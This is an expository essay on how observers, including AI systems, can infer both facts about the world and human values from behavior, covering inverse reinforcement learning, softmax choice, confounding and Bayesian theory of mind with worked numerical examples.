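# What human behavior reveals about the world and about human values, and whether the two can be told apart

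## What an observed action can reveal

A person's actions depend on what they believe about the world and what they want. Someone who crosses the street to avoid a puddle has noticed the puddle and prefers dry shoes, and an onlooker who sees only the crossing learns something about both. Several fields have built methods on this. Economists estimate what commuters or car buyers care about from records of their choices, computer scientists write programs that infer a goal from demonstrations, and psychologists study how people guess each other's thoughts from the way they move. Rawat and Rust show in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) that the economists and computer scientists independently developed nearly the same mathematics.

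A single action is evidence about both the world and what the person wants, which makes the two hard to separate. If someone crosses the street while a parked car hides the pavement from an onlooker, the onlooker can't tell from the crossing alone whether the person is avoiding a puddle or likes the shop windows on the other side.

### The vocabulary, on one drive

Suppose a person driving home comes to a fork. The road on the right is short, and the one on the left is long and follows a river. The person turns left, seen by an *observer*, which is an agent, human or artificial, that watches a person act and draws conclusions.

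The *state* is the person's situation at a given moment, including being at the fork and anything else that affects what happens next, such as a fallen tree across the right road. An *action* is one of the moves available in that state, here left or right. The *dynamics* are the probabilities $p(s'\mid s,a)$ of landing in state $s'$ after taking action $a$ in state $s$. Turning right leads home in ten minutes unless the tree is there, in which case it leads to a U-turn.

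The *reward function*, $r(s,a)$, represents what the person wants by assigning each state and action a number for how much the person wants it. Driving along the river has a high number for a person who likes the river, while every extra minute on the road has a negative number for a person in a hurry. A *policy*, $\pi(a\mid s)$, fully describes what a person does, but not the reasons, by giving the probability of each action in each state, at this fork and at every other.

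In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) call whatever turns a person's wants into actions the *planner*, and define it as a function that takes a reward function and returns a policy. The planner contains all of the person's rationality and all of their biases. One planner compares the two journeys from start to finish and picks the better one. Another, which Armstrong and Mindermann call greedy, picks whatever gives the most reward at the next step, so it might turn toward the river even for a person who will regret the delay.

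Someone who plans ahead relies on beliefs about what each action will lead to, and those beliefs can be wrong. People hit tennis balls into the net and skid on icy roads. Reddy, Dragan and Levine suggest in *Where Do You Think You're Going?* (2018) that such actions may be close to the best available according to the person's *internal model*, the facts and dynamics that the person believes in. (They cite an older finding that people's judgments about thrown objects resemble Aristotle's physics more than Newton's, giving too little weight to inertia.) Economists often assume *rational expectations*, meaning that the internal model matches the real dynamics. This is a strong assumption, as Rawat and Rust note.

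The observer sees actions and some of the states, but not the reward function, the internal model or the planner.

### Softmax choice

Different people in the same state do different things, and one person varies from day to day, so a planner that always picks the single best action will fit almost no real data. The usual repair is *softmax choice*, also known as Boltzmann rationality, which makes better actions exponentially more likely:

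$$\pi(a\mid s)=\frac{\exp(\beta\,Q(s,a))}{\sum_{a'}\exp(\beta\,Q(s,a'))}$$

Here $Q(s,a)$ is the total value, now and later, of taking action $a$ in state $s$, and $\beta$ sets how closely choice follows value. Suppose left is worth one unit more than right. The person then goes left 50 percent of the time at $\beta=0$, 73 percent at $\beta=1$, and about 95 percent at $\beta=3$. *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality* (Pitis, 2026) describes the formula as the default model of stochastic choice in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that trains agents by reward.

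The formula has more than one reading. In the economists' version, as Rawat and Rust explain it, the person picks the best option every time, and the choice only looks random because the observer misses some passing consideration, such as a wish to hear the end of a radio program. In the machine-learning version, the choice itself is partly random, because the person makes errors or likes variety. Tran, Bui and Mai (2026), in *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice*, a review of research on how people choose routes and activities, point out that the readings lead to different predictions about what people would do if circumstances changed.

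Softmax choice also has two known weaknesses. Pitis derives it from a short list of axioms, and the one that most shapes the policy requires that the odds between two actions not depend on which other actions are available. This is plausible when the actions are distinct but wrong when they are similar. If a person is evenly torn between going left on the river road and going right, then splitting the river road into two equally good parallel lanes, and counting each as an option, raises the predicted chance of going left from one half to two thirds. The second weakness matters more for inferring values. Softmax errors are random, and *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) objects that random noise does not cover all the ways people fail to act optimally. If a commuter forgets every Friday that the bridge is shut, an observer who assumes softmax choice will mistake the repeated error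 for a preference for the detour.

### Consequences, hidden facts and values

An observer can take three different things from behavior, and they call for different amounts of guesswork about the person.

The least demanding thing to learn from an action is its visible consequences. If a car turns left and comes out by the bridge twenty minutes later, an observer can learn where the left road leads and how long it takes without knowing the driver's motives. *What 30,000 Hours of Ego-centric Video Does Not Teach* (Dong, Bagchi and colleagues, 2026) measured how much video models can learn this way. The models trained on up to 30,000 hours of footage from head-mounted cameras, worn by some 14,000 people as they handled everyday objects. Each model received the person's movements as an input and had to generate the frames that followed. The generated hands and objects were then scored by how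 well they overlapped with the real ones. On the curves fitted for one model, the overlap levels off near 0.80 for hands and near 0.57 for objects, on a scale where flawless video would score about 0.9. In one example, the hands land almost exactly where they belong, but the sheet of paper they are folding has the wrong shape throughout.

Dong and colleagues suspect that the footage itself is part of the cause. Mass, friction and stiffness are hard to judge from a picture, the hand covers the spot where it touches the object, and cameras don't record force. They leave open whether models that do not generate pixels would do better. Still, the result gives some reason to doubt that watching people is enough to learn how the world works, even when the observer doesn't need to guess anyone's motives.

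Behavior can also give away facts that the observer cannot see at all. A driver slows down before a crosswalk. The driver's car blocks the view of a second car, but the slowing suggests that somebody is stepping into the road. Afolabi, Driggs-Campbell and colleagues (2017), in *People as Sensors*, built this inference into the map that an automated car keeps of its surroundings. Five people drove a simulator through 1,440 encounters with a crosswalk, and in half of them a pedestrian appeared from behind an obstacle. From a portion of these data the researchers estimated $p(a\mid m)$, the probability of a driving pattern $a$ given a map $m$ of what stands where. Bayes' rule then runs the estimate backward:

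$$p(m\mid a)=\frac{p(a\mid m)\,p(m)}{p(a)}$$

where $p(m)$ is what the second car's own sensors had to offer. The maps that came out were better than those from standard mapping techniques.

The calculation contains no term for what drivers want. It works without one because practically every driver wants to avoid hitting people, and the estimate of $p(a\mid m)$ already reflects that shared value. If a driver slows down to look at a building, the map will wrongly show pedestrians.

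An observed action can also reveal what a person values. *Inverse reinforcement learning* infers a reward function from observed behavior, and researchers have applied it on the largest scale to route choice. *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* (2023) reports a 16 to 24 percent improvement in the quality of recommended routes worldwide. According to Rawat and Rust, the inferred reward function has 360 million parameters, draws on 110 million trips, and captures how travelers weigh traffic and distance against hills, safety and scenery. They also describe an earlier study of Pittsburgh taxi drivers that correctly predicted nearly 80 percent of the routes held back for testing.

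Studies of route choice make the opposite assumption from the crosswalk example. They take the roads as given and attribute whatever the roads don't explain to taste. Tran and colleagues show that much besides taste can contribute to that remainder. A traveler who bypasses a toll road might be sensitive to price, but might also have to reach a school by a deadline, have no car available, lack information about the road, or be avoiding congestion. The traveler may even have taken the toll road, with a gap in the GPS record hiding it. A sufficiently flexible reward function can fit all six explanations equally well. In their words, choices reveal payoffs "only relative to dynamics, opportunity sets, information, and shock assumptions" (shocks are passing considerations that the observer misses).

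An observer can infer facts from people's behavior when sure of their values, or their values when sure of the facts, but the observer at the fork in the road is sure of neither.

### The two roads, with numbers

Suppose the observer cannot see down the right road and gives it a 0.2 chance of being blocked. The observer also thinks there is a 0.3 chance that the person likes scenery and a 0.7 chance that the person wants speed. The road's condition and the person's preference are independent at first, because what the person likes has no effect on whether the road is blocked.

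The observer also needs assumptions about how people choose. If the right road is blocked, the person goes left with probability 0.95, whether they like scenery or want speed. If it is clear, the probability is 0.9 for a person who likes scenery and 0.05 for one who wants speed. The observer is also assuming that the person knows whether the road is blocked.

Then the car goes left. We use Bayes' rule to update the probability of each combination, multiplying its prior probability by the chance that it would have produced a left turn and dividing by the sum of these products over all combinations.

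| Right road | Person wants | Prior | Chance of left | Prior × chance | After the left turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| blocked | scenery | 0.06 | 0.95 | 0.057 | 0.13 |
| blocked | speed | 0.14 | 0.95 | 0.133 | 0.31 |
| clear | scenery | 0.24 | 0.90 | 0.216 | 0.50 |
| clear | speed | 0.56 | 0.05 | 0.028 | 0.06 |
| total | | 1.00 | | 0.434 | 1.00 |

The two "blocked" rows now add up to 0.44, up from 0.2, and the two "scenery" rows add up to 0.63, up from 0.3. One turn of the wheel has made the observer more confident of both. The added probability came from the last row, a clear road and a person in a hurry, which was the most likely combination at 0.56 and has fallen to 0.06.

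Seeing the left turn also makes the answers to the two questions depend on each other. If they were still independent, the chance of both a blocked road and a scenery lover would be 0.44 × 0.63, or about 0.28, but in the table it is 0.13. Either explanation is enough to account for the left turn, so evidence for one makes the other less likely, which statisticians call explaining away.

Suppose the observer hears on the radio that the right road is clear. Only the two "clear" rows still apply, and the probability that the person likes scenery rises to 0.216 / 0.244, or about 0.89. If the radio reports a fallen tree instead, the probability falls to 0.057 / 0.190, or 0.30, which is its starting value. When the right road is blocked, everyone goes left at the same rate, so the turn gives no evidence about taste. Learning what the person wants also changes the probability that the road is blocked.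 It should be 0.83 if the person was in a hurry and 0.21 if the person likes scenery, which is hardly more than before the car came along.

Here, *entangled* means that after seeing an action, the observer cannot change an opinion about the world without also changing an opinion about the person's values. Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues (2017), in *Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing*, use "coupled" for the same kind of link between a person's beliefs and desires. *History-Dependent Recursive Preferences in Markov Decision Processes* (2026), a work of economic theory, describes beliefs and tastes as entangled and warns that behavior may not show whether a given circumstance acts through beliefs or through tastes.

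The strength of the link depends on the planner the observer assumes. Under softmax choice, the probabilities 0.95, 0.9 and 0.05 correspond to particular gaps in value between left and right. If $\beta$ doubles while those gaps stay the same, the person chooses more precisely, and learning that the road is clear raises the probability of "likes scenery" to 0.99. With $\beta$ halved, the probability rises only to 0.63. An observer who misjudges how carefully the person chooses will therefore misjudge what the person likes, and cannot detect the mistake from a single turn.

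The assumption that the driver knows the state of the road matters at least as much. A driver who had heard a false report of a fallen tree would also go left when the road was clear. An observer who ignored that possibility and moved to 0.89 would mistake this driver's false belief for a love of rivers.

### The question and three views on it

Much of the interest in this problem now comes from people who build artificial agents. An agent could learn a great deal about the world from what people do. Many researchers would also like it to stay uncertain about what people want, because that uncertainty gives it a reason for *deference*, which means leaving a decision to a person, including the decision to stop the agent. If evidence about the world can't be separated from evidence about people's values, the agent may not be able to do both. Another question is how useful its uncertainty would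 be once it has learned about the world.

Research on separating what behavior reveals about the world from what it reveals about human values reflects three views, which are working assumptions of different traditions more than declared positions. The first is that an observer can estimate the world's dynamics from what visibly follows what, treat them as known, and then infer values. The second is that the observer should infer the world, beliefs and values together, using one probability distribution over all of them. This is called *joint inference*, and people seem to read each other this way in the experiments of Baker and colleagues. The third, which Armstrong and Mindermann defend with an impossibility theorem, is that no amount of behavior fixes a person's values until the observer adds a *normative assumption* about what counts as rational or as a plausible value. Observation cannot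 supply this assumption.

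## The view that the world can be learned first and values afterwards

Suppose an observer has a record of many people's trips, with each person's state and action at every moment. Any set of guesses about the people and the world gives this record a certain probability, its *likelihood*, which is a product of two kinds of terms:

$$L=\prod_{i}\prod_{t}\pi(a_{it}\mid s_{it})\;p(s_{it}\mid s_{i,t-1},a_{i,t-1})$$

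Here $i$ indexes people and $t$ indexes moments. Each $\pi$ term is the probability of what a person did in a state, and each $p$ term is the probability of the state that came next. Rawat and Rust write the likelihood of economic choice data in this form. Values influence the $\pi$ terms, since people tend to choose what they want, but values don't appear in the $p$ terms.

The observer can therefore ignore the $\pi$ terms and estimate the dynamics from the $p$ terms. In the simplest case, this only requires counting. If 200 cars turned left and 150 reached the bridge within twenty minutes, the estimated probability is 0.75, whatever the drivers wanted.

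### Estimating in two stages

The observer estimates values next. For each candidate reward function, the observer works out how a person with those wants would plan under the estimated dynamics, then computes how probable the observed actions would be. The best candidate makes those actions most probable. This calculation requires the person's internal model, which the observer can't see, so the observer assumes rational expectations and uses the estimated dynamics as the person's beliefs. Rawat and Rust explain that with this assumption and enough data, economists can treat $p$ as known. Some newer methods learn directly from the observed transitions and never write the dynamics down. According to Rawat and Rust, these methods still assume rational expectations, but less visibly.

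Most inverse reinforcement learning assumes that the dynamics are already known. Arora and Doshi (2018), in *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, list fully known transition probabilities among the inputs of the classical problem. For when these probabilities are unknown, they describe a method that counts transitions for state-action pairs that occur often enough and treats every rarer pair as leading to a dead end.

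The main attraction of keeping the two apart is that the world can change while people's wants stay the same. A table of past turns is of little use when the river road closes, but a reward function combined with the new dynamics still yields a prediction. Rawat and Rust give an example from Denmark, which has long taxed new cars so heavily, and with so little variation, that past data can't show how buyers would respond to a lower rate. Economists estimated what car owners wanted under the existing tax, then calculated that a lower tax on new cars and a higher one on gasoline would leave most Danes better off, raise more revenue and cut carbon dioxide emissions. That result is only a calculation, but researchers have tested other predictions of this kind. In one field experiment, a model fitted to the control group accurately predicted how behavior changed in the treatment group.

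*Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* took its dynamics from Google's road map, a network of about 200 million states. Each state is a stretch of road, and each action is a turn onto another stretch. A given turn always leads to the same place, so every $p$ term equals one and drops out of the likelihood, leaving only the reward function to infer.

The study's improvement of 16 to 24 percent is the relative increase in how often the recommended route exactly matched the one the person took. For driving, the share of exact matches was 49.6 percent, up from 42.8 percent for a system that ranks routes by travel time plus hand-tuned penalties for things like U-turns. The 24 percent gain was for mopeds and other two-wheelers. The trips came from people who had navigation switched on, so many of them were presumably looking at a suggested route as they drove.

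The researchers didn't need to learn the roads from the drivers, which helped a great deal. Rawat and Rust say a similar project with taxis in Shanghai succeeded because the road network was deterministic and because the goal was to match observed trips rather than predict what drivers would do under changed conditions.

### Learning the dynamics changes the estimate of values

The split has a catch, which is that the dynamics also appear inside the $\pi$ terms. Under softmax choice, the probability of an action depends on its total value, and for a person who plans ahead that value is

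$$Q(s,a)=r(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}p(s'\mid s,a)\,V(s')$$

where $V(s')$ is the value of being in state $s'$ and carrying on from there, and $\gamma$ is a number below one that makes later rewards count for less. So a new estimate of $p$ changes what the same choices imply about $r$.

Suppose a driver turns left 73 percent of the time, which at $\beta=1$ means that left is worth one unit more than right. Suppose also that the observer somehow knows that each extra minute on the road costs this driver 0.1 units. If the left road takes 10 minutes longer, the river view must be worth 2 units to make up for the delay and leave one to spare. If it takes 20 minutes longer, the view must be worth 3. An observer who is unsure about the delay is therefore unsure about the value of the view, and timing both roads with a stopwatch settles the two questions together, even though the stopwatch measures nothing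 about the driver. (This works only if the driver knows the delay as well.)

An agent that learns the dynamics in this way can't keep its uncertainty about values as it was. It could decline to carry out the second stage, but if it has the record, an estimate of the dynamics and any assumption about how people choose, it has everything it needs to update its beliefs about values by Bayes' rule. The $p$ terms let the agent learn about the world without learning about values, but what it learns about the world changes its evidence about values.

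Mistakes about the world also turn into mistakes about values. *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* gives an example from Nottingham, where the map wrongly marks a road as private because it has a gate. Nobody ever closes the gate, so drivers go through. The fitted reward function gave the gated stretch a large positive reward, which would mean that drivers like driving on it. This correction is excellent for recommending routes but wrong as a description of what drivers value.

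It is hard to say how common such cases are. In tests on nine metropolitan areas, the hand-tuned system matched 42.7 percent of drives exactly, a small linear reward function matched 45.5 percent, and a reward function with a separate number for every stretch of road matched 49.3 percent. More than half of the gain came from the separate numbers. Some of these numbers must reflect real local tastes, but they can just as easily compensate for errors in the map, and a better match with the routes people drove is no evidence of which they are doing.

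Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, studied how far such errors, when small, can move the inferred reward function from the true one. They treat everything the observer assumes about how people get from wants to actions, including the dynamics, as one function. They define the distance between two reward functions to be zero exactly when both rank all policies in the same order. They conclude that very mild errors in the assumptions can lead to very large errors in the inferred reward.

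*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reaches a similar result about moving a reward function to a new place. For many models of choice, even a small difference between the old and new dynamics removes the guarantee that the inferred reward is still right. These are worst-case results, and an observer who knows in advance that the reward function belongs to a narrow family can sometimes get a guarantee back. The Google routes improved despite errors like the gate, but an agent that tries to act on people's values, and not just predict their routes, has more reason to care about the worst case.

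### Data are thin where people don't go

Counting works for the roads people take. But people choose roads that lead where they want to go, so the record has plenty of data on good routes and very little on bad ones. Arora and Doshi's survey cites work showing that dynamics estimated from a small set of demonstrations can lead to highly inaccurate results.

More data of the same kind does not always help. Yu (2026), in *On the Capability Separation Between World-Model Policy Learning and Imitated World-Action Models*, proves this with a single decision between two actions. Everyone in the record takes the familiar action, which gives a reward of 1/2. The unfamiliar action gives a reward of 1 in one possible world and 0 in another, and both worlds produce the same record. If a learner tries the unfamiliar action with probability $q$, its expected loss relative to the best choice is $(1-q)/2$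 in the first world and $q/2$ in the second. The larger of these losses is smallest at $q=1/2$, where it is 1/4. A learner that copies the people in the record never tries the unfamiliar action, so it loses 1/2 in the first world. Trying that action once would reveal which world the learner is in.

Yu's learner infers nothing from the fact that nobody takes the other action. In real life this fact is often informative, because people who know their surroundings tend to have reasons for avoiding things. If hikers always walk around a forest even though the way through is shorter, the forest is probably hard to walk through.

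*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Simultaneous Estimation of Rewards and Dynamics* (Herman, Gindele and colleagues, 2016) describes a method that maximizes the whole likelihood at once, and so uses the $\pi$ terms as evidence about the dynamics too. The method starts with dynamics estimated by counting. In each round it solves the planning problem under the current guesses, computes how the likelihood would respond to a small change in each guess, and adjusts rewards and dynamics together. In principle it can also allow the person's internal model to differ from the real dynamics, but Herman and colleagues assumed in their experiment that the two were the same.

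The experiment was a simulation based on a satellite image. A traveler crosses a grid toward a goal, through forest or over open ground. A step goes in the intended direction with probability 0.8 on open ground and 0.3 in the forest, so a short cut through the trees may take longer than the way around. The joint method came closer to the true transition probabilities and to the travelers' policy than a similar method that estimated the dynamics by counting and then held them fixed, and it needed far fewer demonstrations. It also did better when the researchers transferred the learned rewards and dynamics to a second satellite image, where the traveler might have to cross kinds of places that the demonstrations had rarely covered.

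However, the method can learn about the forest from people's absence only by assuming what they want. People may avoid a forest because walking there is slow or because they find it gloomy, and their absence fits both explanations. In the simulation, the reward function depended only on the brightness of the image and the goal, which left little room for the wrong explanation. The simulated travelers were also generated to follow softmax choice exactly and to know the true dynamics. With real hikers, a wrong assumption about taste would distort the estimate of how hard the forest is to cross. The observer gets better data on the forest but loses the main advantage of the split, that assumptions about values could not affect the estimate of the world.

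### When people react to something the observer can't see

So far the $p$ terms have at least been right about the roads people do take. They can be wrong there too. Suppose there is ice on the road on 20 percent of days. Drivers can see it, but it is missing from the observer's record. They slow down on 90 percent of icy days and on 10 percent of dry days. On ice, 5 percent of slow drives and 20 percent of fast ones end in a crash. On a dry road the rates are 0.5 percent and 1 percent. With one drive a day, 10,000 days look like this:

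| Surface | Speed | Drives | Crashes | Crash rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| icy | slow | 1,800 | 90 | 5% |
| icy | fast | 200 | 40 | 20% |
| dry | slow | 800 | 4 | 0.5% |
| dry | fast | 7,200 | 72 | 1% |
| both | slow | 2,600 | 94 | 3.6% |
| both | fast | 7,400 | 112 | 1.5% |

Slow driving is safer than fast driving on both surfaces, but the observer has only the last two rows, in which it looks more than twice as dangerous. This is because 69 percent of the slow drives are on ice, compared with 3 percent of the fast ones.

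To plan, the observer needs to know the crash rate if someone sets the speed regardless of the surface. For slow driving, statisticians write this as $P(\text{crash}\mid do(\text{slow}))$, to distinguish it from $P(\text{crash}\mid\text{slow})$, the rate among people who happened to slow down. If everyone always drove slowly, the rate would be 0.2 × 5% + 0.8 × 0.5%, or 1.4 percent. If everyone always drove fast, it would be 0.2 × 20% + 0.8 × 1%, or 4.8 percent. Collecting ten times as many trips would only bring the observer's estimates closer to the misleading figures of 3.6 and 1.5 percent.

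The error then leads to wrong conclusions about values. Suppose two drivers mind losing time equally, but one slows down on more days. An observer who believes that slow driving causes crashes, and assumes that drivers believe it too, will conclude that the more cautious driver minds crashes less.

Economists' models rule this situation out by assumption. In the version Rawat and Rust describe, people may act on passing considerations that the observer misses, but these considerations cannot affect the next state. A driver's wish to hear the end of a radio program meets this condition because it changes the route but not the road. Ice does not, because it affects both the driver's choice and the result. Afolabi and colleagues used this kind of hidden cause when they inferred an unseen pedestrian from a driver's braking. But an observer who wants to know what braking *does* has to remove the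 hidden cause's influence from the data.

Systems that learn from video of people can have the same problem. People carry a full cup slowly and an empty one quickly. If the video doesn't show whether the cup is full, it will show more spills when people move slowly. A model that learns to predict the next frame from the current frame and the person's movements will then learn that moving slowly spills coffee.

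Yu also examines *world-action models*, robot controllers that first predict a future scene and then infer which action goes with it. Because they predict the future, they might seem to understand the effects of actions better than plain imitators do. Yu proves that, with perfect training on the same demonstrations, they choose each action exactly as often as the imitator would. If $h$ is the situation so far and $y$ the predicted future, then

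$$\sum_y p(y\mid h)\,p(a\mid h,y)=p(a\mid h)$$

which is just the demonstrators' own frequency of action $a$. Predicting the scene may still make learning easier in practice, as Yu stresses. To compare actions, though, a system needs $P(y\mid h,do(a))$. Demonstrations can supply this if they contain every action under consideration and if no hidden factor influences both the action and the outcome.

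### What the remedies cost

The obvious remedy is to measure the ice. With a sensor on the road, the observer can compare slow and fast drives on the same surface and recover the correct rates of 1.4 and 4.8 percent. But somebody has to suspect ice first, then record it for every trip, along with anything else that drivers react to. Even then, there may be too little to compare, because the more sensibly people respond to a danger, the less their behavior reveals about what would happen if they ignored it. Only 200 of the 10,000 drives are fast drives on ice. If every driver slowed down on every icy day, there would be none, and the sensor couldn't show how dangerous it is to drive fast on ice.

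When the hidden factor can't be measured, an *instrumental variable* may help: something that changes people's actions but has no other connection to the outcome. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026), a thesis, uses instrumental variables to learn from data with hidden causes. In the icy road example, suppose the police enforce a low speed limit on days chosen at random, and everyone obeys. The crash rate is 1.4 percent on those days and about 2.1 percent on ordinary days. Since the choice of days has nothing to do with the weather, the difference must come from speed.

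This method gets the direction of the effect right, but it measures the effect only on drives that the limit slows down, and nearly all of those are on dry days. The limit prevents about 0.9 crashes per 100 of those drives, whereas the difference between everyone driving fast and everyone driving slowly is 3.4 per 100 drives. Good instruments are also hard to find. If the police enforced the speed limit mainly in bad weather, for example, the original problem would return.

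The most reliable remedy is for the observer to experiment, for instance by setting the speed with a coin flip. A single try was enough in Yu's two-action example only because the outcome was certain. Telling a crash rate of 1.4 percent from one of 4.8 percent takes about 400 drives at each speed by the usual statistical standards (a 5 percent risk of a false alarm and an 80 percent chance of detecting a real difference). About 25 of those 800 drives would end in a crash.

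An observer who experiments can learn the dynamics without relying on other people's choices, and can then use those choices as evidence about values alone. The Google study was in a similar position because its road map came from another source. Many developers avoid dangerous experiments by training agents in simulators. But a simulator needs the right crash rates before it can teach an agent how fast to drive on ice, and Rawat and Rust describe building an accurate model of the environment from limited data as a deep, unresolved problem.

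## The view that world, beliefs and values should be inferred together

The ice that distorted the crash statistics was missing from the observer's record, but the drivers saw it and slowed down because of it. Their caution is therefore evidence about the road. With the same figures as before, a single slow drive raises the probability of ice from 20 percent to 69 percent. An observer without an ice sensor can learn about the road from how people drive, but this requires a theory of what the drivers can see, what they conclude from it and what they are trying to do.

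Psychologists call the ability to explain behavior by what people think and want *theory of mind*, and *Bayesian theory of mind* turns it into a calculation. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum introduced the model in *Bayesian Theory of Mind* (2011) with the example of Harold, who walks across campus to the library one Sunday and finds the door locked. He may have thought the library was open, or he may have been almost sure it was closed but needed a book so badly that he came anyway. If he is carrying a book that is due tomorrow, he may have known the library was closed and come to use the drop box. Harold could take the same walk because he badly wanted a book but doubted the library was open, or because he mildly wanted one and was confident it was open, so an observer has to infer his desires and beliefs together.

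### Running the chain backward

The experiments that Baker and colleagues published in 2017 put a hungry student in Harold's place. Three food trucks (Korean, Lebanese and Mexican) serve a campus that has only two parking spots for them. From his office door the student sees the Korean truck in the near spot, but a building hides the far one. He walks past the Korean truck, rounds the building, finds the Lebanese truck, and turns back to eat Korean. People who watch this conclude that he likes Mexican food best and Lebanese least, and that he expected to find the Mexican truck behind the building, even though that truck never appears in the scene.

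According to the model, the student perceives whatever is in his line of sight, updates his beliefs, and then plans a route that trades the value of each lunch against the length of the walk. The observer runs this chain backward from the action $A$:

$$\Pr(B,D,P,S\mid A)\;\propto\;\Pr(A\mid B_1,D)\;\Pr(B_1\mid P,B_0)\;\Pr(P\mid S)\;\Pr(B_0,D,S)$$

The left side is the probability of one complete story about the student: his beliefs $B$ ($B_0$ before he looks and $B_1$ after), his desires $D$, his percepts $P$, and the situation $S$, which is where he and the trucks are. The sign $\propto$ means the observer computes the right side for every possible story and then divides each result by their total, as in the table for the two roads.

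The factors on the right follow the student if one reads them from the end.

- $\Pr(B_0,D,S)$ is what the observer thinks before the student does anything. Baker and colleagues made the student's possible beliefs and desires about equally likely.
- $\Pr(P\mid S)$ is what the student sees from where he stands. They computed it geometrically, as the area around him with no wall in the way.
- $\Pr(B_1\mid P,B_0)$ is how he revises his beliefs. The model has him use Bayes' rule, so a look at the far spot rules out every arrangement of trucks that doesn't match it.
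- $\Pr(A\mid B_1,D)$ is the planner. It is softmax choice, applied to what the student believes and not to the facts.

For a longer walk, the calculation repeats at every step.

Suppose a Korean lunch is worth 5 units to the student, walking around the building subtracts 1, and coming back subtracts 1 more. If he values Mexican food at 9, he gains 3 by finding the truck there and loses 2 by not finding it, so he should go only if he thinks there is at least a 40 percent chance it's there. If he values Mexican food at 15, he gains 9 by finding it and should go if the chance is above about 18 percent. An observer who sees only the walk can't tell whether he likes Mexican food moderately and thinks the truck is fairly likely to be there, or loves it and thinks the truck is unlikely to be there. When the student turns back from the Lebanese truck, the observer can drop the idea that he was hoping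 for Lebanese food, but still can't tell how much he wanted Mexican food or how likely he thought he was to find it.

### Two experiments about lunch

In Experiment 1, sixteen participants with usable data watched short animations of such walks, in which they could see both parking spots even when the student couldn't. They then rated how much the student liked each truck and what he had first believed about the far spot. Baker and colleagues analyzed 73 of the 78 animations, leaving out five in which no combination of beliefs and desires made the student's route sensible.

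In Experiment 2, 176 people saw 19 drawings of a person's path past three food carts, but not the carts. They judged which of six arrangements of an Afghan, a Burmese and a Colombian cart was the real one. The Afghan and Burmese carts could also be closed, which makes 6 × 2 × 2 = 24 possible worlds. Baker and colleagues told the participants that the person preferred Afghan food to Burmese and Burmese to Colombian, and would keep searching for the best cart that was open.

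On one path, the person walks to the north spot, continues until the west spot comes into view, and returns to the north spot to eat. The person would have stopped at an Afghan cart in the north on first reaching it, and wouldn't have returned to a Colombian cart there while a better one might be open in the east, so the northern cart must be Burmese. The person gave up on the Afghan cart after looking west, so it must be there but closed, which leaves the Colombian cart in the east. Participants overwhelmingly chose this arrangement. A longer path is not always more informative. When the person looked north, west and east before returning west, three arrangements fit the rules, and participants were less sure.

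The table shows how closely the model and three simpler rivals matched people's average judgments, as correlations.

| Model | Desires (Exp. 1) | Beliefs (Exp. 1) | Cart locations (Exp. 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| full chain | 0.91 | 0.78 | 0.91 |
| the person already knows where everything is | 0.72 | −0.02 | 0.63 |
| walking costs nothing | 0.75 | 0.10 | 0.46 |
| motion cues, with no beliefs or desires | 0.62 | 0.77 | 0.61 |

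A model in which beliefs are always true cannot represent the student's false hope, so it predictably failed on beliefs. It also did worse on desires, because it had to explain the detour without the hope that caused it. This is good evidence that people infer beliefs and desires together.

The motion cues in the last row, such as whether the student is moving toward a given truck, predicted belief ratings as well as the full chain did. Experiment 1's belief ratings alone therefore don't show that people reason through perception and planning. The evidence for the full chain is that it did well in all three columns. The cue model did worse on desires and cart locations, even with ten fitted weights for the first experiment and 48 for the second. But the full chain's 0.91 for desires is weaker evidence than it seems, because the 73 animations fall into seven types, and within a type its predictions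 about desires had almost no relation to people's ratings.

All these numbers measure agreement with the human participants' judgments. The student they watched was a triangle on a screen with no real lunch preference, so nobody could check whether those judgments were correct.

### Known values make the world readable

The participants in Experiment 2 could work out where the carts were because they knew what the person wanted. Suppose they had known only that the person liked Colombian food least. If the Afghan and Burmese carts traded places and the person's liking for them traded too, the person would take the same path. So no path, however long, could show which of the two carts was where. In Experiment 1, the participants could see the trucks and had to infer what the student believed and wanted. Neither experiment required participants to work out a hidden world and unknown values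 at the same time.

The same dependence appears whenever someone learns from a person who knows more. Shafto, Goodman and Frank (2012), in *Learning From Others*, point out that most models of learning treat data as randomly collected facts, when much of what people learn from is the result of somebody's goals. Suppose someone presses both buttons on a two-button machine and a light comes on. The left button alone might have been enough, or the right one alone, or the machine might need both. All three explanations fit the event, so if the person was only fiddling, each keeps its starting probability of one third.

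Now suppose the person knows how the machine works, wants the light, and presses an unneeded button only one time in ten. The probability that both buttons are necessary rises to 1 / (1 + 0.1 + 0.1), or 0.83. The learner has used the person's choice to discover something about the dynamics that the visible consequences didn't show. But if the person simply enjoys pressing buttons, the learner has mistakenly treated the choice as evidence about the dynamics.

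### Drivers as sensors

Afolabi and colleagues, who inferred the presence of a hidden pedestrian from a driver's braking, used a short version of this calculation. If drivers always see what is in front of them and always want to avoid it, their beliefs match the situation and their desires are constant. The long formula then reduces to $\Pr(S\mid A)\propto\Pr(A\mid S)\Pr(S)$. The researchers made these assumptions nearly true in their simulator by asking drivers to hold a steady speed of 10 to 15 miles per hour and stay in their lane, which left little reason to brake except for an obstacle.

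Afolabi and colleagues also tried the method on video clips of real streets, using moments when a pedestrian was present but could have been hidden from a car behind. A map with no information about where the pedestrian stood gave the true position a probability of 0.064. This rose to 0.257 if the driver had stopped and to 0.080 if the driver was slowing down, but fell to 0.002 if the driver was moving fast. When a driver failed to react, then, the method nearly ruled out the place where the pedestrian was standing. They attribute this partly to having few such cases in the data, but one would also expect it from a method that treats a driver as a sensor that never misses anything.

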